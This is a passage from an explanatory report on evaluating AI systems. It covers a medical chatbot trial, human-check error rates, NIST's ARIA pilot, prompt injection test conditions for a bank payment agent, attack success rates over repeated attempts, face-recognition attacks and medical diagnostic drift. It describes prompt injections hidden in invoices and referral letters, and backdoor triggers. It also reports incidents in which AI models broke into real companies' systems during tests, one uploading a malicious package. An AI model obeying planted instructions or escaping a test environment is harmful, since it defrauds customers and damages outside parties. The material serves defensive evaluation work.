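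These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and the researchers also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. A company that wants to automate a routine task could still build its own families by writing several versions of each real request, and count a success only when the model handles them all.

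### A trial of medical chatbots with the public

Repeated runs still don't test how the user affects the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial at the University of Oxford to measure this effect.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home, such as someone with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group produced 600 answers, with no more than two from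 any participant.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. Their choice of action was no better than the control group's, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

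The transcripts show where the correct answers got lost.

| Stage | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because people left out important information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete message, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

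The larger loss came afterwards, when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions (236 questions in all) when people using the models scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the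 right course of action in all ten repeats or in none. The 300 simulated conversations therefore provided little more information than 30 would have.

The trial took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score would not show that. The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully than symptoms they have read about, though they might also be more frightened. The trial is strong evidence that a model's score can differ greatly from what its users achieve, but much weaker evidence of how large that gap is for a current product.

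### Why a human check does not simply multiply error rates

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. At the bank, staff check only the payments that the fraud program holds back, so they cannot catch the 5% of frauds, 500 a day, that it lets through. Multiplying that 5% by the 10% that a member of staff working alone would miss therefore gives a combined miss rate, 0.5%, that is far too low.

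Suppose the bank instead asks staff to check every telephone transfer, with the program's verdict on the screen. There are 400 frauds a day among these transfers, and the program misses half of them. The share of frauds missed after the check is

e × m + (1 − e) × o

Here e is the share of frauds the program misses, m is the share of those misses that staff fail to correct, and o is the share of the program's correct alarms that staff overrule.

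Multiplying the two error rates gives an expected miss rate of 50% × 10%, or 5%, which is 20 frauds a day. This calculation assumes that m is 10% and o is zero. But staff may well miss the same frauds that the program misses, and seeing "no fraud" on the screen can lead them to check more quickly. If staff fail to correct 40% of the program's misses and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct alarms, the bank misses 22.5% of these frauds, or 90 a day.

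Over-reliance means accepting automated advice that one should have rejected, and it raises m. In the Oxford trial, one participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". People can also rely on a system too little, which raises o. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and worse than the system did alone. In another study, doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

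The same formula, applied to all of a system's decisions, shows how easily a checker can make the results less accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time and a checker corrects half of its errors, the error rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. But if the checker also overrules 3% of the system's correct answers, that adds 2.85 points, and the error rate ends up 0.35 points higher than it would be without the check. The more accurate the system, the fewer correct answers a checker can overrule before the check does more harm than good.

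The bank could measure both m and o by adding payments with known answers to the staff's queue, including some that the program gets wrong. It should keep those payments rare, because staff who find a fraud in every second payment will probably stay more alert than staff who find one in a thousand. The bank could also measure how much the program's verdict sways staff by having a second group check the same payments without seeing it.

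### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried combining tests of the model with tests on people in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models. Each application did one or more of three jobs: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals or planning trips. These jobs are harmless stand-ins for serious ones. A plot spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information.

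The pilot had five steps:

1. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. The meal planner had to explain how to make hamburgers and hot dogs, then adapt the recipe for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease.
2. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their guardrails, the rules about what an application must withhold and what it must share.
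3. In field testing, 19 people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip, until they had what they needed.
4. Annotators labelled the resulting conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.
5. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk, and combined them into a Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx).

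*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how CoRIx combines scores in a tree, mostly by averaging. The annotators' answers to each question produce one score, and the average of those scores is the annotators' score for that kind of test. The testers' questionnaires are scored the same way, except that field testing uses the median question score instead of the average. The score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores. Model testing has only the annotators' score, since no outside testers took part. The application's overall score is the highest of the three results.

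NIST (2025) published the scores for three applications.

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
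| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest combined score) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. A buyer who relied only on model testing would have thought the trip planner nearly free of risk and would not have learned that the television guide's users were unhappy. Field testing alone would not have revealed the meal planner's poor answers to the script.

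These scores could easily have been different, though. The television guide's field testers gave it 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of those five scores is 5.00, but the average is 3.33. Using the average would lower the guide's field-testing score to about 3.46, and its overall score would then be its red-teaming score, 3.55. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a small number of scripted conversations. Taking the highest of three noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the risk. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications, partly because the pilot did not calculate the uncertainty in the scores.

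The people supplying labels and ratings could not always tell what had gone wrong. Annotators judging whether an application had broken a guardrail could not tell in 15% of their initial judgements. The television guide's field testers reported no spoilers, but the annotators recorded some guardrail violations in field testing. Testers may not recognise a spoiler for a series they have not seen. The two results may also be consistent, because the annotators counted it as a violation when an application withheld information it should have shared.

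Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division that runs such evaluations, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is often not enough to describe an AI system. The tree of scores is more useful than the number at the top, because a developer can trace a bad score down to the question that caused it. NIST does not intend ARIA for certification or oversight, and a pilot with 19 field testers is too small to support either.

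### Which level of test to pay for

Few organisations have the resources to run every kind of test on every system. The choice of tests depends on where in the product a correct answer from the model is most likely to end in a wrong result.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a fixed set of questions | Models that lack the basic ability | Variation between runs, and everything users do |
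| Repeated and reworded runs of whole tasks | Inconsistent agents and errors that build up over many steps | Users who leave out information or reject good advice |
| Simulated users | Some failures in long conversations | The variety of real people |
| Red teaming | Failures that people provoke on purpose | How often those failures occur in ordinary use |
| A trial with real users | What people achieve with the system | Rare failures, and effects that take months to appear |

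User trials can be cheaper than expected. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. With 600 answers, a trial can measure a success rate of 35% to within about 4 percentage points. But if none of those answers contained a dangerous failure, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 200, by the rule of three. Measuring rare failures therefore requires many more answers, which only automated tests can supply. User trials are best for measuring the common losses that automated tests miss.

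It makes sense to discard weak candidates with the cheap tests first, then run a user trial on the one or two that remain. The trial needs a control group that works without the system. Without one, the Oxford researchers would have learned that people using the models did worse than the models alone, but not that people using a search engine identified more conditions than those using the models.

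A single session cannot show whether people gradually come to depend on a system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to useful products, including programming tools whose users may have lost skills over time. Because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they cannot show how common the problem is. The paper's suggested remedy of testing people again later, without the system, is still practical. The bank could occasionally ask staff to judge payments with the program's verdict hidden, since staff who can no longer recognise fraud cannot catch the program's mistakes.

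When an agent issues refunds by itself, there are no staff to test, so the money is better spent on running whole tasks many times and checking every action the agent takes. The bank's fraud program, by contrast, presumably gives the same payment the same score every time, so repeated runs would add nothing, and the bank should spend the money on finding out what its staff do with the alarms.

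## Turning a sector's threats into test conditions

The bank's fraud program misses half of the frauds in telephone transfers, but the damage is limited because only 4% of frauds are committed that way. Suppose criminals notice the weakness and move all 10,000 of a day's frauds to the telephone. The same program would then miss 5,000 frauds a day instead of 500. At €200 each, the bank would lose €1 million a day instead of €100,000.

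A hazard, such as worn equipment or an unusual patient, is a source of harm that doesn't involve a hostile person. Past records are often a fair guide to how frequently a hazard will cause trouble, but a poor guide to threat vectors, which are routes by which a hostile person can make the system fail or do harm. A vector may have no recorded incidents only because nobody has discovered it yet. Attackers weigh effort against reward and repeat what works, so it could become common soon after someone does.

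### Success over repeated attempts

An attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attackers that succeed within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that many jailbreak studies count a harmful request as a success if any of up to K answers is harmful, so their success rates are shares of requests, not of answers. A researcher can raise such a rate just by making more attempts per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival with a treatment to three-year survival without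 it.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often strong prompt injections worked on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The table compares Gray Swan's results, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the formula's predictions.

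| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction for 100 attempts is much too high, probably because 4.7% is an average over attacks that often work and attacks that hardly ever do. Applying the formula to an average gives an upper limit on the chance of success for attackers who only repeat the same attack, but attackers who learn from each failure can exceed it.

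An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, the attacker's access (what they can see and change) and their budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target system and plots success against the number of calls used. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen success rate. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once and 230 for a 90% chance.

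A budget should include money and working time as well as the number of calls, because some attacks need other models or heavy computation to prepare each prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also recommends that testers report how varied their attempts were, because a hundred near-copies of one prompt can give very different results from a hundred different prompts.

### From assets to test conditions

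An evaluator can turn a sector's threats into tests in seven steps.

1. List the assets and the harm that would follow if an attacker reached them. The bank's assets include customers' money, their personal data and its ability to make payments at all. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, sort attackers' goals into stopping a system from working, corrupting its outputs, extracting private information and, for systems that generate content, getting round the limits on their use.
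2. List who would gain from each harm and what access they have. An outsider may only be able to submit payments and see which go through, while an employee may be able to alter the training data. Some attackers will ignore the model and steal a password. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be the larger risk.
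3. Collect candidate threat vectors from public catalogues and from the sector's own incidents.
4. Write each vector as a test condition. It should state the attacker's access, attempts and budget, define success and set a pass criterion before anyone sees a result.
5. Rank the conditions by how severe a success would be and how feasible the attack is. Past incidents show that an attack is feasible, but their absence should not take a severe vector off the list.
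6. Test with attackers who adapt. The testers should know how the defence works and change their approach after each failure. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.
7. Add and retire vectors on a schedule. The bank can retire a vector when the route no longer exists, for example because it has closed a payment channel. An attack that has merely stopped working should stay in the test, since a later update could let it work again.

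Some attacks are too hard to test for directly. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, and no one can try every possible trigger. The National Academies suggest that testers plant a backdoor themselves and check whether the monitoring software detects when it is triggered.

### Public catalogues of threats

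NIST's catalogue is a good source for what is technically possible. Evaluators can find evidence of what attackers do in ATLAS, a database of techniques for attacking AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level based on the strength of the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reserve the label "feasible" for techniques that have worked in a research setting. These levels can help with the ranking in step 5.

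OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", giving a model more power to act than is safe, now ranks third. OWASP (2025) also publishes a separate top ten for agents.

These catalogues cover AI systems in any sector. A bank also needs to know how fraudsters work, whether or not they attack an AI system. MITRE built its Fight Fraud Framework from real incidents, with help from banks including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Lloyds. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) describe its seven tactics in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*. Five come from MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks. The two new ones are positioning, in which a criminal with access prepares accounts or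 data, and monetisation, in which the criminal turns stolen assets into usable money. A test of the fraud program could therefore start when the criminal prepares an account, well before the fraudulent payment.

The framework includes a technique only if the institution can observe its effects during the incident, which also makes success in a test easier to define. It leaves out frauds with no digital step, so the bank would have to add those, such as forged cheques, from its own records.

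### One vector from incident to result

Suppose the bank adds a language-model agent to handle held payments. Customers can upload a document, such as an invoice, to explain a payment, and the agent can then release the money. Staff later find that the agent released a fraudulent payment after reading an invoice containing hidden instructions.

This is a prompt injection. One incident shows only that the attack is possible, so the bank writes a test condition to measure how often it would succeed.

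| Element | Test condition |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal outside the bank who does not know which model it uses |
| Access | Can upload documents and see whether the payment goes through |
| Attempts and budget | Up to ten documents and one hour of work per payment |
| Cases | 200 invented fraudulent payments in an isolated copy of the bank's system |
| Success | The copy's ledger shows that the agent released the payment |
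| Pass criterion | The whole 95% confidence interval for success within ten attempts is below 5% |

The testers get 3 payments released with their first document and 12 within ten attempts. The success rate is 6%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%, so the agent fails. If the bank had allowed only one attempt, the rate would have been 1.5% and the top of the interval about 4.3%, and the agent would have passed.

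Reading the result from the ledger avoids disputes about what counts as success. Some of the 12 releases might be ordinary mistakes, so the testers also submit ten harmless invoices for each payment. The agent releases 2 of these 200 invoices, which suggests that the hidden instructions caused most of the 12 releases.

The bank can then report that outside attackers with no knowledge of the model got 6% of fraudulent payments released within ten attempts, and estimate what the attack is worth to a criminal. If these payments average €3,000, ten attempts bring in about €180 on average, and a single attempt brings in €45. Refusing a payment after one rejected document would therefore cut the criminal's average gain by three-quarters without any change to the model, but it would annoy honest customers who upload the wrong file.

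### 107 scenarios for financial services

A large bank may use AI in dozens of ways, and writing test conditions for all of them takes a long time. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing evaluation scenarios in bulk. The team, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, followed human-centred design, which starts from the needs of the people who use a system or are affected by it.

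The researchers spoke to 17 experts in US financial services. A worksheet guided the discussions, with questions about each use of AI, the people involved, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The experts named six uses:

- defending against cyberattacks
- helping software developers
- gathering evidence of financial crime
- reporting suspicious activity to the authorities
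- drafting credit memos, which support lending decisions
- assisting call-centre staff

The researchers then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to expand the six uses into 107 scenarios. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a narrative and an objective for red teamers. Two researchers checked every scenario, and the team adjusted its prompts at each stage before asking more experts for a final review.

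The scenarios cover only one sector, although the team had piloted the worksheet with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis. The experts came mostly from very large institutions and described only internal uses, so customer-facing chatbots are missing. The risk categories come mainly from a single NIST document. The team has not yet reported testing any AI system with the scenarios.

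The published list describes what each AI system does, such as screening customers' transactions against sanctions lists, but it does not specify an attacker. A separate rubric has questions about what attackers can do and what they want, but the researchers have not formally tested it with experts. Its printed questions about the red-teaming objective repeat the ones about the use case, apparently by mistake. A bank could use the scenarios to list its systems, users and harms, but it would still have to add the attacker's access, the number of attempts and a pass criterion.

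The number of scenarios for a use also does not indicate how risky the use is, because the researchers aimed for roughly the same number for each. A plain average over all 107 scenarios would give sanctions screening about the same weight as writing short notes about changes to computer code.

### Average, worst attack type or expected loss

Suppose the bank tests two agents against five types of attack. Each successful attack costs €3,000.

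| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | 5% | 0% |
| Stolen customer account | 5% | 0% |
| Impersonated supplier | 5% | 0% |
| Many small payments | 5% | 0% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 5% | 20% |
| Average success rate | 5% | 4% |
| Worst attack type | 5% | 20% |
| Loss per 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over the types | €150,000 | €120,000 |
| Loss per 1,000 attacks, all of the most successful type | €150,000 | €600,000 |

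Agent B has the better average and loses less money if attackers spread their efforts evenly. But once attackers discover that hidden instructions work, Agent B loses four times as much as Agent A.

Real models can be just as uneven. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that last rate to 57.1%. The average of 0% and 78.6% is 39.3%, a poor guide to either setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split for an OpenAI model, which resisted attacks in chat better than those arriving through tools and outside content.

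Some developers do not publish enough detail to reveal such gaps. VentureBeat's spring 2026 comparison of developers' safety documents found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

Scoring by the worst attack type, as testers of face recognition already do, exposes a weakness like Agent B's. But the score depends on how testers divide attacks into types, and with few cases per type, the highest rate may be partly due to chance. This method also treats an attack that any outsider could carry out the same as one that needs an employee's help.

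Expected loss accounts for these differences, but it requires estimating the number of attackers, which will grow if the attack pays. The bank should therefore calculate the loss for a stated attacker who concentrates on the most successful type, and show how the result changes with the number of attacks. This method suits frequent financial losses. For harms that no one would accept at any price, the result for the worst attack type is the better measure. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends naming such failures in advance. If one occurs in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again, whatever the overall score.

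An average is still useful for tracking progress on a fixed set of attacks. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on one Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, similarly notes that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts do not rule out success by a more skilled attacker. He still advises against deploying a system where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

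### Scoring security apart from accuracy

Some evaluators would assess security separately from accuracy. The two need different skills, and a security result can go out of date as soon as someone invents a new attack. A combined score could also let high accuracy offset a fatal security weakness.

These are good reasons to report two numbers, but both should come from the same version of the system at the same settings. Vassilev and colleagues note that systems built for accuracy alone tend to be less resistant to attacks, and that making them more resistant can lower their accuracy. They recommend measuring such qualities together whenever someone proposes a new defence.

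Suppose the bank adds a filter that rejects suspicious documents. It cuts the success rate of hidden instructions from 6% to 1%, but it also rejects 3% of honest customers' invoices. If the security team tests the agent with the filter on and the accuracy team tests it with the filter off, the bank will have two good results, but no single version of the agent can achieve both.

### Publishing threat lists

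Published threat lists could teach criminals new attacks, although some criminals already know any attack drawn from real incidents. An attacker would gain far more from the exact test documents and from knowing that one of them works against a particular bank. The bank should keep both private, at least until it has fixed the weakness. Choong and colleagues argue that even healthcare and intelligence organisations could share their general methods and scenarios while protecting sensitive data and results.

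Threat lists go out of date, but their broad categories last longer than individual techniques. OWASP's 2026 edition kept all ten categories from the year before and changed the order of eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly and has begun issuing rapid reports on major incidents. A bank could keep its broad categories for years, review its test conditions every few months and reconsider its ranking after each serious incident.

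### When the test itself does harm

A realistic attack in a badly isolated test can harm people outside the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had instructions describing a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

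Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

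Singapore AISI advises evaluators to isolate tests from live systems and connected services. The bank's copy should contain invented customers and have no link to the payment network. Before the first attack, an engineer should try to reach the internet and the live ledger from inside the copy, because a written instruction that the test is a simulation will not stop a real payment. Someone with the authority to shut down the test should watch the copy's outgoing traffic.

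## Sector measures for identity checks, medicine and payments

Identity checks, medicine and payments face different attackers and laws, so no single score suits all three. In each sector, an evaluator needs to know which harm matters, which attacks and hazards cause it, how to measure them, and which standard or rule applies in 2026. This section starts with identity checks because their testers already score each type of attack separately.

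### Identity checks: false matches and false non-matches

A face-recognition gate at an airport compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. It can let in someone who is using another person's passport, or turn away the rightful owner. The software gives each pair of images a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold T. Two error rates describe the result:

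false match rate = pairs of different people that score T or more / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person that score below T / all pairs of the same person

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) relates both rates to the threshold and ranks programs by their false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate. Biometric Update reported that the best programs in 2020 had false non-match rates of 0.25% to 0.35% on visa photographs and mugshots, at a false match rate of one in a million.

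If 100,000 honest travellers a day use gates with a false non-match rate of 0.3%, the gates will turn away 300 of them each day. If 100 impostors a day each carried a random stranger's passport, gates with a false match rate of one in a million would let one through about every 27 years.

Impostors look for a passport whose owner resembles them, and the false match rate for such pairs is higher than the average for random pairs. Identical twins are the extreme case, and NIST (2022) tested them separately, partly on photographs from Twins Days, an annual gathering of twins. Evaluators concerned about borrowed passports should also test pairs of people of the same sex and similar age and appearance.

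Police and border agencies also search for one face in a large database, which gives the program many more chances to make a false match. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 1.6 million people would produce 1.6 false matches on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 80% of searches would produce at least one. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in 160 million. NIST therefore tests database searches separately from one-to-one checks.

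The latest results on searches date from August 2026. In a statement published by asmag, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said its program came first on mugshots, including a search of 12 million identities, and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than the company's 2025 entry.

Vendors choose which of NIST's many rankings to advertise. ROC (2025), a US company, advertised itself as the top Western vendor in a test of checking travellers against visa and border photographs, where it ranked third worldwide. News reports of the results can also get the units wrong. Biometric Update gave ROC's miss rate in a search of 1.6 million people as just below 0.001%, but NIST usually prints these rates as shares, so the real figure may be 0.001, which is 0.1%. In a million searches, the higher rate would mean about 1,000 misses instead of 10.

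### Masks, photographs and screens

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor something artificial, such as a photograph held up to the camera. Neither of the two matching rates covers these attacks. A photograph of the right person should match the passport, so a better matching program may be easier to fool this way.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, defines separate measures for presentation attacks:

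- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine people whom it rejects as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of attacks that get all the way through, because the system both accepts the fake as a live person and matches it to the target.

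Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of three types of attack.

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a screen | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All attacks pooled | 450 | 48 | 10.7% |

The pooled rate depends on how many attacks of each type the laboratory ran. If it tried another 1,350 printed photographs and the system rejected them all, the pooled rate would fall to 2.7%, but mask attacks would still succeed 30% of the time. The standard therefore requires a separate rate for each type. Testers summarise several types of similar difficulty by reporting the highest rate, not the average.

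Even the separate rates have margins of error. By the rule of three, the system could accept up to 2% of printed photographs, and the interval for masks runs from about 23% to 37%. If the laboratory used only one mask, the 150 attempts would mostly measure the quality of that mask.

A system that rejected everybody would have an attack error rate of zero, so buyers also need the rate at which it rejects genuine users, measured at the same setting. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so buyers and certification schemes choose their own. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. NIST's digital identity guidelines set requirements for US federal agencies' online identity checks, and the 2025 revision added controls against forged and injected video.

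### Morphed photographs and injected video

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If an applicant gets a passport with one, both people may be able to travel on it. The traveller's face and the passport are both real, so a test for masks at the gate would not detect the problem.

NIST tests software that detects morphs, which are photographs that blend the faces of two or more people. Its August 2025 guidelines show that accuracy depends heavily on the software used to make the morph. A detector that examines a single photograph can catch up to 100% of morphs, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs, if its developer trained it on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, its detection rate can fall below 40%. Detectors that also have a trusted second photograph, such as one taken at the gate, caught 72% to 90% across different kinds of morph.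 A passport office that cannot predict which software attackers will use should plan for the detection rate on unfamiliar morphs.

Injection attacks bypass the camera. When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank's app asks for a short video of their face. An attacker can use software that imitates a camera to feed the app a synthetic video of another person. Laboratory tests that only hold masks and screens in front of a phone don't cover these attacks.

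Standards for testing defences against injection are newer. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and an ISO/IEC committee has been working on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Testers have to specify more than they would for a mask, because the result depends on both the quality of the video and how the attacker controls the device. An app that detects the false camera will reject even a perfect synthetic face, but it may accept a poor one if it misses the camera.

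### What made these tests possible

Testing by attack type became established for identity checks partly because the task is narrow. The system only has to decide whether a live person is at the camera and whether it is the right person. The laboratory knows both answers because it makes the mask and hires the person who wears it.

Physical attack samples also helped, because a second laboratory can buy the same silicone, follow the same recipe and check the first one's result. The samples set a rough scale of difficulty too, from a printed photograph, which costs almost nothing, to a good mask, which takes money and skill.

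The sector also has independent testers. Accreditation bodies, including a NIST programme, check that private laboratories are competent to run biometric tests. NIST also runs its own tests on images that developers never see, and repeats them often. By March 2020, it had published 16 editions of its one-to-one report in under three years.

Injected video weakens the second of these supports, because attackers can copy and improve software far faster than they can make masks. A laboratory that certifies an app against current video generators may have to test it again within a year.

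### Medicine: missed illness and needless alarms

A diagnostic program can miss an illness or raise a false alarm. The basic measures are sensitivity and false alarms per 100 patients, both at the threshold the hospital will use, or net benefit, which combines the two.

The main hazards are changes in equipment and in the mix of patients, which made the first Epic sepsis model so unreliable a guide from one hospital to the next. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a disease. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which could affect the program in either of these ways:

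| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 |
| New scanner, specificity falls to 90% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 1,080 |
| New scanner, sensitivity falls to 60% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 555 |

Staff would soon notice twice as many false alarms. They would probably not notice the fall in sensitivity, although it quadruples missed cases, because total alarms fall by only 5%, which could happen by chance. To detect the fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to find out what happened to patients the program did not flag and calculate sensitivity separately for each scanner.

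Comparing the scans themselves would give an earlier warning. If the new scanner's images are brighter or sharper than the old one's, the hospital knows to retest before any patient is harmed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, has a research programme on such methods. The programme aims to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and understand what causes its performance to change, according to FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

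Hospitals also face deliberate attacks. An intruder could add a tumour to a scan or remove one, perhaps to support an insurance claim or to blackmail the hospital. Someone could change a blood-test result in a patient's record. If a language model summarises incoming documents, a patient who wants a particular drug could hide an instruction in a referral letter.

A paired test is a good way to measure the effect of these attacks. The evaluator runs the same cases with and without the alteration and counts the correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a program gets 180 of 200 clean cases right. After the alteration, 30 of those 180 become wrong, and 5 of the other 20 become right. The attack success rate is 30 / 180, or 16.7%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 77.5%, a net loss of 25 cases. This understates the number of patients the attack would harm, because the 5 new correct answers offset 5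 of the 30 new errors.

A third run with harmless changes, such as an extra sentence about parking in the referral letter, shows how many of these errors the attack caused, as the harmless invoices did for the bank. Results for altered scans, altered records and planted text should be kept separate, for the same reason as the results for masks and photographs.

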